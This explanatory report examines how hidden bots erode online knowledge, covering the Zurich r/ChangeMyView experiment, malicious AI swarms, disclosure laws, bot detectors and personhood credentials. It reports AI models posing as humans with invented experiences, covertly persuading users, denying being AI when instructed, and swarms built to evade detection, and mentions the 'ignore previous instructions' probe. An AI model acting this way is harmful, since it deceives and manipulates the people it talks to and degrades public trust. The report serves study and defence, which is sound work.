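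In *Real Fakes*, Harris (2022) extends this argument to fake people, including bots, and argues that fakes threaten knowledge when they are likely to occur in a given place, whether or not any exist there. The mere ability to make fakes isn't enough, because people have always been able to lie and we still learn things from one another. In the ten-accounts example, the evidence is weak even if every account belongs to an independent human, because a single operator was a real possibility.

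On this view, the motive to fake something matters as much as the technology for doing it. Harris notes that the possibility of fakes casts more doubt on a report that a politician used a slur than on a report that the politician uttered a platitude, since hardly anyone would bother to fake the platitude. Similarly, the dishwasher's owner should worry more about bots when an account recommends a brand than when it suggests checking the drain hose.

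Philosophers disagree about how likely fakes must be before they destroy knowledge. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* considers whether Pritchard's theory of knowledge could dismiss deepfakes as improbable, and concludes that it can't easily do so. Pritchard avoided defining risk by probability so that his theory could handle lotteries, where a ticket holder doesn't seem to know that the ticket will lose, however long the odds. But for someone deciding whether to eat at a restaurant, the probability is what matters, whether or not it amounts to knowledge.

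*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* accepts that fakes reduce information but doubts that they are a serious threat. In nature, signals can stay honest despite mimics because sender and receiver share an interest, the signal is physically hard to fake, faking leaves the sender worse off than honesty would, or others punish cheats. The paper argues that photographs and videos are protected in similar ways. It also points out that fakes work only while people trust the originals. If deepfakes became so common that people stopped believing videos, the deepfakes would stop working.

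This reply is weaker for bots that write text. In 2022 a convincing deepfake took skill, equipment and time, but someone using a language model can make up a complaint about food poisoning with less effort than a real customer needs to write one. Punishment does little to deter an operator who can open another account. And the argument that fakers need trust to survive doesn't apply to those who want to destroy it, such as propagandists who spread contradictory stories so that people stop believing anything.

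### Recordings as a backstop

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, examines how fake recordings affect ordinary testimony. People can usually rely on what others tell them, partly because people who lie or get things wrong risk their reputations. Recordings strengthen this incentive to be accurate in two ways. They can correct a false statement afterwards, as the White House tapes did when Richard Nixon denied his part in the Watergate cover-up. People are also more careful about what they say happened when they know someone may have filmed it.

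Rini mainly fears that after a few public disputes over whether a recording is real, people will trust any recording no more than a person's word. Recordings could then no longer settle disagreements between witnesses, and people would have less reason to tell the truth. This worries Rini more than the possibility that people will believe deepfakes.

One objection is that people have doctored photographs for over a century without any such collapse. Rini replies that videos grip people more, and that machine learning lets a faker respond quickly to a challenge. If someone doubts a recording today, a second one from another angle strongly supports it. But a faker with good software can supply the second recording too, which is the same problem as with the ten accounts.

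Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, thinks that Rini misdescribes how people learn from recordings. On his account, people relied not just on the camera but on a practice in which editors, photographers and laboratories follow rules, and in which manipulation can end a career. Digital editing made manipulation easy, but people went on trusting news photographs because the profession punished it. Harris similarly argues that a viewer can learn from a video on a trusted site even if fakes are everywhere else, just as a parent who has heard rumours of poisoned sweets can still let a child trick-or-treat at houses the family knows. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, adds that whether people believe a fake doesn't necessarily depend on its technical quality.

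I find this reply convincing for newspapers and for forum members whose record a reader knows, because readers have always relied mostly on trust in the source there. But it offers little help with strangers, who have no editor and often no record. Habgood-Coote also suggests that people may check different sources of testimony against each other, so that no single kind has to serve as the backstop. This works only if the sources are independent, and an operator with many accounts can fake that independence.

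### Counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to fake people regardless of what they say. In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, quoted at length in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called them "counterfeit people" and compared them to counterfeit money. He wanted to outlaw making them and passing them along. He worried that they would exploit people's fears to control their attention, until citizens either accepted whatever the systems' owners wanted or stopped paying attention. He thought either outcome would destroy democracy, which depends on informed consent. Even if people learned to expose the counterfeits, he expected enormous damage to trust.

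The comparison with money fits particularly well when people use others' comments as a sample of opinion. A forged banknote can buy a loaf of bread, but it reduces the value of everyone else's money. Likewise, a bot's comment may be polite and correct, but it makes any count of how many people hold a view less meaningful.

Some readers of Daily Nous thought Dennett had undermined his own case. His earlier philosophy holds that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as a believer helps predict its behavior. If that works for a chatbot, they asked, in what sense is the chatbot counterfeit? Others answered that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person, so a bot could have beliefs in his sense and still deceive people by posing as a human. That answer seems right to me, and the ten-accounts example doesn't depend on whether bots have beliefs, since ten real people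 on one payroll would do the same harm. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls the essay alarmist. Dennett's prediction about democracy is indeed a conjecture, which he didn't support with any measurements.

### Swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes swarms that a capable operator might build. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying their tone and content, adapt to how people react, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes such swarms from ordinary botnets and from sets of fake personas that humans still direct. Evidence that a campaign uses AI to write its posts therefore isn't enough to show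 that it is a swarm.

People have often caught a single operator running many accounts because the accounts posted the same text at the same times. Detection software looks for similar patterns. A swarm of bots could avoid these patterns by giving each account its own slang, interests and schedule. Schroeder and colleagues worry most about "synthetic consensus", in which apparently independent voices from different communities seem to agree. This could sway people, who often adjust their views to what others seem to think. Combining many judgements also no longer cancels out errors, because the operator chooses which errors the swarm makes.

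Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and suggest that people may respond by moving to smaller communities or relying more on accountable news outlets. The separate abilities they describe mostly exist already, but the effect of a whole swarm on public opinion is a projection, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of that effect.

### The Zurich experiment

The best-known test of hidden bots in a real community took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post opinions there for others to argue against, and they award a symbol called a delta to replies that change their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on the forum. They described the experiment in an abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

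The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the bot. For every reply, language models wrote 16 drafts, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a random delay, typically around 15 minutes. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

| Who wrote the comment | Comments that earned a delta | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
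| Models that saw only the post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Models that also saw the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| A model trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The personal details, which another model had guessed from each poster's history, made no clear difference. The researchers reported that nobody on the forum raised concerns that these comments came from AI. Truth-default theory predicts this when nothing odd happens.

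The gap between bots and humans is large, but the comparison has weaknesses. The researchers randomly assigned posts to different bots, but not to bots or humans. Their human figure covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who wrote only a quick line, while each bot comment was chosen from 16 candidates. The two better bots also did better than about 98% or 99% of users who had posted at least 30 comments, which partly addresses this problem. The bots commented on 1,061 posts, but the results cover only 478 because the researchers excluded posts that were later deleted. If people who ignored their replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posters would have been unusually willing to award deltas.

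A delta also records only what someone said publicly at the time, and the change of view may not last. Because no bot disclosed that it was a bot, the experiment can't show how much the bots' success depended on passing as human.

The content of the comments suggests that passing as human may have helped. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that moderators later released. Although the forum was devoted to arguments, the bots appealed to personal experience in 65% of these comments and claimed an identity, such as a member of a profession or a survivor of trauma, in 43%. They cited outside sources in 75%, and relied on sources rather than experience more than human commenters do. Readers could look up a cited law or report, but they had no way to check the invented experiences.

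The moderators told the community about the experiment on 26 April 2025, about a month after the researchers contacted them. Users objected that nobody had asked for their consent and that the bots had profiled them and invented painful experiences. Reddit's chief legal officer announced legal action and called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers later decided not to publish the full results, and the ethics committee promised stricter reviews that would involve online communities beforehand.

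The researchers worked in a real forum because earlier studies had used paid participants who knew they were being observed. That is a real limitation, but it doesn't settle whether it was acceptable to experiment on people without asking them. The dispute has also left other researchers with only the comments and a short abstract, not a full paper. The released archive doesn't show which version of the bot wrote which comment, and it contains fewer than the 1,783 comments reported in The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

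### The case for small effects

Sceptics can point to the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), in which participants used a chatbot in their daily lives for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, which would take someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 51st. Some of the other participants had a single, openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot. Their views moved by 0.36 standard deviations, which would take the same person to about the 64th percentile.

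The researchers chose basic income because they expected people to be easy to persuade about it, so eight weeks of hints on abortion or immigration might have even less effect. Timing could explain part of the tenfold gap, if the open conversation was fresh in people's minds when they answered. Still, the result suggests that an AI has to argue openly to change many minds, and people can notice and resist open argument.

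Evidence from earlier propaganda campaigns also supports the sceptics. In research cited by Schroeder and colleagues, Eady and others found that 1% of users saw 70% of the material from the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign. They detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Jaidka and Ahmed mention reports of more recent influence campaigns that used language models and failed to gain traction. On this view, operators have always had enough text but too few readers, and bots that write more posts still have to get people to look at them.

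I think the sceptics are right that nobody has shown a large effect of hidden bots on public opinion, but their evidence doesn't cover everything people fear. Participants in the eight-week experiment knew they were using a chatbot but didn't know its purpose. On r/ChangeMyView, people could see that the comments were trying to persuade them but didn't know that a machine had written them. Neither experiment surrounded anyone with accounts that appeared to agree independently, which is where the damage should be greatest, judging by the ten-accounts example. The Russian campaign used many accounts, but people ran it, and they couldn't hold a tailored conversation with every reader.

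### When the bots are declared assistants

If most of the machines people talk to are assistants that identify themselves as AI, nobody mistakes them for witnesses or counts them as members of the public. They can still supply arguments, and some evidence suggests they do this well. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) found that a bot widened the range of arguments people raised, even when they knew it was AI.

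The effect on shared knowledge is harder to predict, because an assistant may make each person more accurate while making them all less independent. Take the people from the ten-accounts example, who judge claims correctly 60% of the time, and give them an assistant that is right 90% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show the trade-off:

| Size of group | Majority of independent people is right | Everyone repeats the same assistant |
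|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 11 | 75% | 90% |
| 101 | 98% | 90% |

One person or a small group does better by asking the assistant. A large group does better if its members think for themselves, because their separate mistakes cancel out. If they all rely on the assistant and it is wrong, all 101 people are wrong and nobody notices. Real groups would fall between these cases, since some people would ignore the assistant and others would have knowledge of their own.

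Using several assistants would help if they made different mistakes. A few companies' models answer most questions and learn from much of the same text, so their errors probably overlap. Which column of the table is closer to the truth depends on how much those errors overlap on the questions people actually ask. Similar prose is not good evidence of overlapping errors, because two models can favor the same words and still give different answers.

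Assistants may also reduce the number of people who post first-hand reports. Before a model could learn which part makes a dishwasher leak, an owner had to write about it. If owners ask an assistant instead of visiting a forum, they get a quick answer, but the next owner won't find a post saying whether it worked. This is a conjecture about the long run, and people may well keep posting about new products and unusual faults, which assistants are least able to help with.

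Hidden bots can also reach people through assistants that are openly labeled as AI. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They infer that the sites exist mainly for the programs that collect text to train language models. An assistant trained on their articles could repeat the network's claims as its own, and the "AI" label wouldn't reveal their source.

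Labelling a bot lets people count independent sources correctly. Someone who asks the same assistant ten times knows that they haven't consulted ten sources. People lose this advantage when others pass on an assistant's answers as their own. If ten neighbours recommend the same dishwasher repair because they all asked the same assistant, the owner has heard one opinion, even though every neighbour is human.

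## Can asking, labels or detectors settle the question?

There are three ways to find out whether a stranger online is human while leaving everyone anonymous. A person can ask, a law can require bots to identify themselves, and a platform can run software that looks for bots. All three work best on bots whose operators aren't trying hard to hide them.

### Asking the stranger

*REALITYTEST* (2026), a study by researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute, looked at how people ask whether they are talking to an AI and how models answer. The researchers gave 784 people from 49 countries short invented scenarios, such as a chat with a bank or a dating match, and asked what they would say next to find out.

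Participants asked outright in only 31% of the 3,152 responses. Another 18% were personal questions, such as "Are you married?", and 11% were requests for something a bot might not be able to do, such as a video call. Only 3% were tricks, such as telling the other party to ignore its previous instructions, although these were among the most effective approaches in Jones and Bergen's games. In the remaining 37%, participants didn't probe at all, even though the researchers had asked them to. They asked outright least often in the dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match.

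The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models, each given a role, such as customer service agent, but not told whether to admit to being an AI. Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted it 92% of the time, GPT-5.1 86%, Claude Opus 4.6 66%, GPT-4o 13% and Mistral Large 8%. Rates for six speech models ranged from 10% to 57%. Among the text models, the wording of the question explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of model did.

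Text models also disclosed that they were AI least often in the roles where people have most to lose. They did so 72% of the time when collecting information for a service, but only 23% of the time in financial scams and 17% in dating.

An operator can also tell a model to lie. The researchers added the sentence "Never say you are AI" to the instructions of the three text models and three speech models that had most often disclosed that they were AI. Disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had disclosed almost 90% of the time when it had no role to play, now did so less than 5% of the time.

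This makes a denial weak evidence. Across the whole evaluation, models admitted to being an AI in 45% of their answers, claimed to be human in 35% and dodged the question in 20%. If 20% of accounts are bots, these bots answer as the models did, and humans always say they are human, then a denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.35 and lowers the chance that the account is a bot from 20% to 8%. If operators have told their bots to claim to be human, and the bots always obey, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 20%. The person asking doesn't know whether the operator has given that instruction.

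People also learn little when the other party dodges the question. On the crisis helpline described earlier, human counsellors failed to address it in 182 of 1,157 conversations (16%), close to the models' rate of 20%.

An admission is more informative than a denial, because few humans claim to be bots. If 5% of bots admit it and one human in 1,000 jokingly claims to be one, an admission raises the chance that a stranger is a bot from 20% to 93%. Asking is worthwhile, since it takes little effort and sometimes exposes a carelessly configured bot, but it can't establish that a stranger is human.

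### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is the broadest disclosure rule in the West. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says it places two duties on providers, who develop a system or put it into use under their own name, and two on deployers, who use one in their work.

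The most important duty here, in Article 50(1), requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to tell them that they are dealing with an AI. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* notes an exception when this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. People do so badly at spotting bots in text chats that a provider of a fluent bot could seldom rely on that exception. Covington, another law firm, explains that the notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction.

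Providers must also mark AI-generated output so that software can recognise it. This duty has applied since 2 December 2026 to generative systems that were already on the market in August. Rules on making watermark detectors work together follow on 2 February 2027. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest, and tell people when they use systems that recognise emotions or sort people by physical traits. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

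The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the guidelines cover AI agents as well as chatbots but exclude simple rule-based automation. An account that posts from fixed templates would therefore need no notice under Article 50(1), although it counts as a bot in this report.

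American state laws are narrower. These are some of the main ones:

| Law | Who has to disclose | When | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's BOT Act | People who use a bot to mislead someone in order to make a sale or influence a vote | In any such conversation | July 2019 |
| Utah's AI Policy Act, amended in 2025 | Businesses that use generative AI with consumers | When a consumer clearly asks; licensed professionals must volunteer it in high-risk cases | May 2024 |
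| Maine's chatbot law | Businesses that use chatbots with consumers | When a reasonable consumer could take the bot for a human | September 2025 |
| New York's companion law | Operators of AI companions | At the start and at least every three hours | November 2025 |
| California's companion law | Operators of companion chatbots | When a reasonable person could take the bot for a human | January 2026 |

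Most of these laws concern businesses and their customers. A bot that argues about films on a forum, without selling anything or discussing an election, would fall outside all five. Utah's general rule also applies only when someone clearly asks whether they are talking to a human or an AI, and fewer than a third of the responses in *REALITYTEST* contained a clear question.

The disclosure rules work mainly on operators who can be found and fined, such as a bank, which will add a notice to its chatbot. A fraudster who connects a language model to a dating profile probably counts as a provider under the AI Act, but is already breaking more serious laws and is unlikely to obey the disclosure rules.

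Platforms' own rules on AI content differ widely. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found 18 social media platforms with policies on disclosing or labelling it. Four, including X and LinkedIn, don't require users to disclose AI content but describe how they detect and label it themselves. Medium requires disclosure of AI-written text but exempts help with grammar, outlines and fact-checking. Such rules mostly cover posts, so a labelled post may come from a person who used a chatbot rather than from a bot.

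Deciding what needs a label can also be hard. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) audited platforms' labels under EU law in August and September 2026. The researchers coding the posts at first agreed only moderately on some of the criteria for a deepfake, partly, they said, because the EU's guidelines were hard to apply to such varied material.

### What a missing label means

If some bots carry labels, people may assume that unlabelled accounts are human, and this is partly justified. Suppose 1,000 accounts include 800 humans, 150 bots whose operators obey the law and 50 bots whose operators don't. Before labelling, a random account has a 20% chance of being a bot. After the 150 bots are labelled, 50 of the 850 unlabelled accounts are bots, or 5.9%.

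But those 50 are the ones people most need protection from. Deceptive bots made up 5.0% of all accounts before labelling, and they now make up 5.9% of unlabelled accounts. So although an unlabelled account is much less likely to be a bot than before, it is slightly more likely to be a deceptive one. Someone worried about fraud would be wrong to relax just because there are fewer hidden bots.

*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested how people react to missing labels on images. In the study, 877 Instagram users in Germany saw 12 posts and were asked whether the events in the pictures had really happened. Six pictures were real, and AI had generated or altered the other six. One group saw no labels. Two other groups saw labels on three of the six AI pictures, which said "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other.

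On a scale from 0 (definitely not authentic) to 1 (definitely authentic), either label lowered ratings of the labelled pictures by about 0.09. People who saw labels on some pictures rated the unlabelled ones 0.019 higher, a change about a fifth as large. Pawelczyk and colleagues call this increase an implied authenticity effect.

The increase was 0.024 for real pictures and 0.011 for unlabelled AI pictures, though the latter was not clearly different from zero. The experiment was too small to show whether the two increases really differ. If they do, the labels mostly helped people accept real pictures.

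Participants could reasonably have reacted more strongly to a missing label. Half of all the pictures were AI pictures, but only three of the nine without labels were, so a missing label should have raised the chance that an ambiguous picture was real from 50% to 67%. But participants couldn't know how many AI pictures lacked a label, and neither can people on a real platform. A missing label is almost no evidence that an account is human when few bots comply with labelling, but it becomes strong evidence when nearly all of them do.

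Explaining the labels may not be enough to prevent this effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which putting warnings on disputed content made items without a warning seem more credible, even after researchers had explained the policy to participants. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe a more promising result from 2020, when Pennycook and others found that adding "verified" labels to some headlines removed the unearned credibility of the unlabelled ones.

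All of these experiments used pictures or headlines. A missing label might matter more on a chat partner than on a picture or headline, because the label concerns who is speaking, or it might matter less, because people seldom think about bots until something seems odd.

### Software that looks for bots

Automated detectors can examine an account's behaviour, its text or the device behind it. Their error rates depend heavily on which of these they use and on how much information they have about the bots they are meant to detect.

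La Gatta and colleagues compared people, detectors and combinations of the two on their purpose-built social network. The bots learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to spread their message while evading an automatic detector. The researchers combined all the participants' reports into one verdict per account, giving more weight to participants who had been right more often. They don't report false-alarm rates, but the rates below can be calculated from their other figures because about half of the accounts were bots. The last column assumes the same hit and false-alarm rates where only 5% of accounts are bots.

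| Who judged | Bots caught | Humans wrongly flagged | "Bot" verdicts that were right | The same where 5% are bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' reports combined | 51% | 26% | 67% | 9% |
| BotBuster, a detector trained on older Twitter bots | 60% | 49% | 56% | 6% |
| A language model trained on this network | 79% | 34% | 71% | 11% |
| Several trained detectors combined | 68% | 14% | 83% | 20% |
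| Trained detectors and participants combined | 68% | 10% | 87% | 25% |

Detectors that had not been trained on data from this network were little or no better than guessing, with accuracy between 39% and 56%. They improved greatly once the researchers trained them on labelled accounts from the same experiment. A platform facing a new campaign would have to find enough of the campaign's bots before it could train a detector this way.

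Adding people's reports to the trained detectors reduced false alarms further. People and detectors agreed barely more often than chance, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. La Gatta and colleagues report that another combination, meta voting, had the best balance of hits and precision, with an F1 score of 0.801. That score must be an error, because F1 can't exceed the average of the two rates it combines, here 0.741 and 0.746. After correction, the combination in the last row of the table has the best balance.

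The comparison included only 80 bots, all from one kind of campaign, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The low agreement between people and software probably applies more widely.

Detectors that read only text have trouble with short messages. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) applied EditLens, a detector trained on English text, to German texts written by humans and AI. Its AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.99 for summaries of textbook chapters, 0.73 for newspaper passages and 0.57 for chat messages cut to 25 words. A detector trained on German chats would probably do better, since a simple classifier that learned word frequencies from the same messages reached a d′ of 1.7, compared with about 0.25 for EditLens. Still, a forum can infer very little about a detector's accuracy on one-line replies from the vendor's error rate for essays.

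Checks on participants' typing or software worked better on the survey platforms described earlier, although an expert's agent evaded most of Zhang and colleagues' tests.

### Asking a language model to judge

A platform might instead use a language model to judge whether an account's messages come from a bot. GPT-5 did better than people at this when it had to choose between two answers. When models judge one message at a time, they need a threshold for labeling it as a bot's, and they often set that threshold badly.

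In Laubrock's pilot work, four commercial models judged German chat messages that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written in a casual style. None labelled more than 16% of these messages as AI under any prompt. GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Opus at most 14%. Yet Opus's confidence ratings separated AI messages from human ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt. So Opus could tell the messages apart to some extent, but its threshold for answering "AI" was far too high.

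The main study covered six smaller models whose weights anyone can download. Laubrock compared each base model, trained only to predict text, with the assistant that developers made from it through further training, called post-training. Measurements of the models' internal states showed that every model contained the information needed to tell AI texts from human ones. Their answers mostly didn't reflect this information, and post-training lowered their d′ by a further 0.34 on average. In some cases, a model's answers rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

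Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts came from AI, either 20% or 80%. By Bayes' rule, moving from the first figure to the second multiplies the odds that any given text is AI by 16, because the prior odds go from 1 to 4 up to 4 to 1. The models' odds, measured from the probabilities they gave to the answers "AI" and "human", changed by these factors:

| | Factor by which the odds rose |
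|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 16 |
| Six base models | 1.2 to 4 |
| Five of the six post-trained models | 39 to about 56,000 |
| The sixth post-trained model, OLMo 3 Think | 3.4 |

The base models gave the stated share too little weight, as Kahneman and Tversky's participants did, while most post-trained models gave it too much. This is partly because post-trained models give more extreme odds in general, to the texts as well as to the share. When Laubrock allowed for this, the share still gained weight in most models, but not all. The wording also mattered. For one model, the factor fell from about 42,000 to about 270 when the sentence named the share of human texts first.

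These were small models, and larger ones may use a stated share better. Either way, a platform can have a model score messages without including the share in the prompt, measure how often known bots and known humans get each score, and then combine those rates with the share itself using Bayes' rule. The share then counts exactly once, and the platform can update it without changing the prompt.

### Thresholds and appeals

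Even a very good detector makes mostly wrong accusations where bots are rare, for the same reason as the judge in the first table. Take a detector with a d′ of 3, about the level of the classifier that identified the AI teammates, on a site with 100,000 accounts of which 5% are bots:

| Threshold | Bots caught | Humans flagged | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the midpoint | 4,666 of 5,000 | 6,347 of 95,000 | 42% |
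| 1.5 standard deviations higher | 2,500 of 5,000 | 128 of 95,000 | 95% |

With the threshold at the midpoint, the detector correctly classifies about 93% of both bots and humans, yet most of the accounts it flags are human. The stricter threshold misses half of the bots, but moderators can act on the flags it produces.

A platform can work out the threshold it needs. If bots are a share p of accounts, and a fraction q of accusations should be right, then:

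highest acceptable false-alarm rate = hit rate × [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − q) ÷ q]

Suppose 5% of accounts are bots. For 95% of its accusations to be right, even a detector that catches every bot must wrongly flag no more than one human in 361. If only 1% of accounts are bots, the limit is one in 1,881. A vendor can't show that a detector meets either limit by testing it on a few hundred people.

The threshold also needs revising as the share of bots changes. If that share fell to 1% on this site, perhaps because the detector had removed most of the bots, 79% of accusations at the stricter threshold would be right, down from 95%.

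One way to catch more bots without accusing more humans is to run the detector only on accounts that other evidence already suggests are bots. On La Gatta and colleagues' network, 26% of all accounts were bots, compared with 47% of those that participants had reported once, so a single report multiplied the odds that an account was a bot by about 2.5. If reports were equally informative on the site with 5% bots, and the detector's errors were independent of them, 64% of its accusations against reported accounts at the midpoint would be right. However, this approach leaves unreported bots unchecked, and nearly half the bots on La Gatta and colleagues' network were unreported.

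The right threshold depends on what happens to flagged accounts. The midpoint may be acceptable if the platform only asks for another check or limits how fast an account can post. It isn't acceptable for permanent bans, because the platform would ban 6,347 people.

Appeals can correct many of these errors, but only if people use them. Suppose the site flags accounts at the midpoint and bans those that fail an appeal, and that 95% of humans and 10% of bots who appeal pass. If everyone appeals, the site bans 4,199 bots and 317 humans, so 93% of its bans are right. If half of the flagged humans lose their accounts because they never appeal, the site bans about 3,330 humans and only 56% of its bans are right. Many people would give up an account on a small forum rather than argue with its moderators, so a site that relies on appeals should make them quick and leave the account working until the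 appeal is decided.

An appeal also needs evidence other than writing style. Someone whose formal style set off the detector will probably write a formal appeal, and a language model can write a moving one. A moderator who rereads the same posts may repeat the software's mistake. A long posting history from before language models, or confirmation from a member who has met the person, would be much better evidence, but newcomers often have neither.

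## Can proof of personhood replace guessing?

With questions, labels and detectors, a site treats an account as human until something suggests otherwise. A site can instead ask people to prove they are human before it trusts them. Proof of personhood is a credential showing that its holder is a distinct human, ideally without revealing who they are. It can be far stronger evidence than a conversation, but people can rent out their credentials, and anyone without one looks more suspicious than before.

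### When to ask the humans instead

The detector from the previous section has a d′ of 3 and a threshold at the midpoint. If 5% of a site's 100,000 accounts are bots, it misses 334 of them, and about 0.4% of the accounts it doesn't flag are bots. The site can ask the flagged accounts for proof and trust the rest. If 90% are bots, the same detector misses 6,013, and 39% of the accounts it doesn't flag are bots.

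Asking everybody for proof also becomes more worthwhile as the share of bots grows. At a share of 5%, the site has to inconvenience 19 humans for every bot it stops, but at 90% it inconveniences only one human for every nine bots.

For decades, websites have used CAPTCHAs to check that visitors are human. These are puzzles, such as reading distorted letters, that once only people could solve. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a program that passes every challenge in a widely used version, reCAPTCHAv2, with no more attempts than a person needs. Newer tests that look for a realistic sequence of actions still stop some AI agents, but one adaptive solver overcame each new defence within months. The puzzles have also become harder for people. If bots pass a test as often as humans do, the likelihood ratio is 1, and passing is no evidence that a visitor is human.

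Even before software could solve CAPTCHAs, bot operators could get past them by paying people to solve them. By 2010, this cost as little as a dollar per thousand CAPTCHAs. At that price, solving one for each of 10,000 fake accounts would cost $10. So a site needs to check both that a human is present and that the same person hasn't already opened thousands of other accounts.

### One operator, many accounts

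In a Sybil attack, one actor controls many accounts that pass as separate participants. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) studied this in computer networks that give the same task to several machines to guard against failures. The protection disappears if those machines all belong to one attacker.

Douceur proved that such a network can't rule out the attack without a central authority that certifies identities, except under conditions that no large network meets. All participants would need nearly equal resources, because an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass 50 tests at once. Everyone would also have to take the tests at the same time, or the attacker could pass them one after another under new names.

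Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If a forum admits anyone three members vouch for, an attacker who gets three accounts in can use them to admit as many more as they like.

Researchers have tried to make vouching more reliable by studying who is connected to whom. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), systems such as SybilGuard and SybilRank assume that honest members are well connected to each other and have few links to false accounts. If so, trust that spreads a few steps outward from known people should seldom reach false accounts. Schoenebeck and others showed that attacks at the edge of the network defeat some of these methods. Bots that chat well could weaken the assumption further, because real people may befriend them.

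An authority that limited each person to one account would help most with judging crowds. In the earlier example, a 1% chance that one operator ran all ten accounts cut the odds in favour of their claim from 58:1 to 1.6:1. If the limit reduced that chance to 0.01%, the odds would rise to about 30:1.

### How a personhood credential works

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a general design for such an authority. It relies on two things that AI systems can't do: pass as a person in the physical world and break modern cryptography. The process has four steps:

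1. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a government. They appear in person or show something they could only have obtained that way, such as a passport. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given this person a credential, issues one, and keeps as little information as possible.
2. When a site asks for proof, the person's phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the site that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the person holds a valid credential which nobody has yet used on this site.
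3. The phone gives each site a different pseudonym. A site can therefore refuse a second account from the same credential, but two sites can't match their users, even if the issuer helps them.
4. The credential expires or needs regular renewal, which limits the use of stolen or sold ones. The holder can have a lost credential revoked. A site that bans someone can block their pseudonym, so they can't simply return with a new account.

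If people can easily replace a lost proof-of-personhood credential, a thief gains little by stealing one. But easy replacement also makes it harder for the issuer to stop one person from collecting several.

The limit is one credential per person per issuer, and Adler and colleagues want there to be several issuers. A site that accepts five issuers would let one person open up to five accounts. They think this is worth accepting because a single issuer would have too much power over everyone. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) has since begun to formalize the idea, with optional extras such as proof of age.

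Porcelli describes how this could work with the digital identity wallets that European Union countries must offer. The wallet would show its owner's state-issued identity data to one issuer, which would sign a batch of tokens without seeing them. This is like signing a sheet of paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The owner's browser would spend one token per session on each site. The site could check the signature but not learn whose token it was, and the issuer couldn't recognise the token later.

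If each issuer *i* gives each person *k*ᵢ tokens per period, one person can appear to a site as at most *n* visitors, where *n* is the sum of *k*ᵢ over the issuers the site accepts. With three issuers and 20 tokens from each, the limit is 60. But the current wallet design lets people hold several pseudonyms with the same issuer, and each pseudonym could collect its own batch, so the limit won't hold for each person until wallets prevent this.

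### What people can show when they enrol

A credential is only as good as the check behind it. These are the main options:

| What people show | Does it limit each person to one? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A government identity document | Yes, if the issuer checks for duplicates | About 850 million people have no official ID |
| Their irises (World ID) | Yes, within one operator's system | People have to trust a private company with a scan |
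| Acquaintances who vouch for them | Only loosely | False accounts can vouch for one another |
| A phone's face or fingerprint reader | No | One person can unlock several phones |
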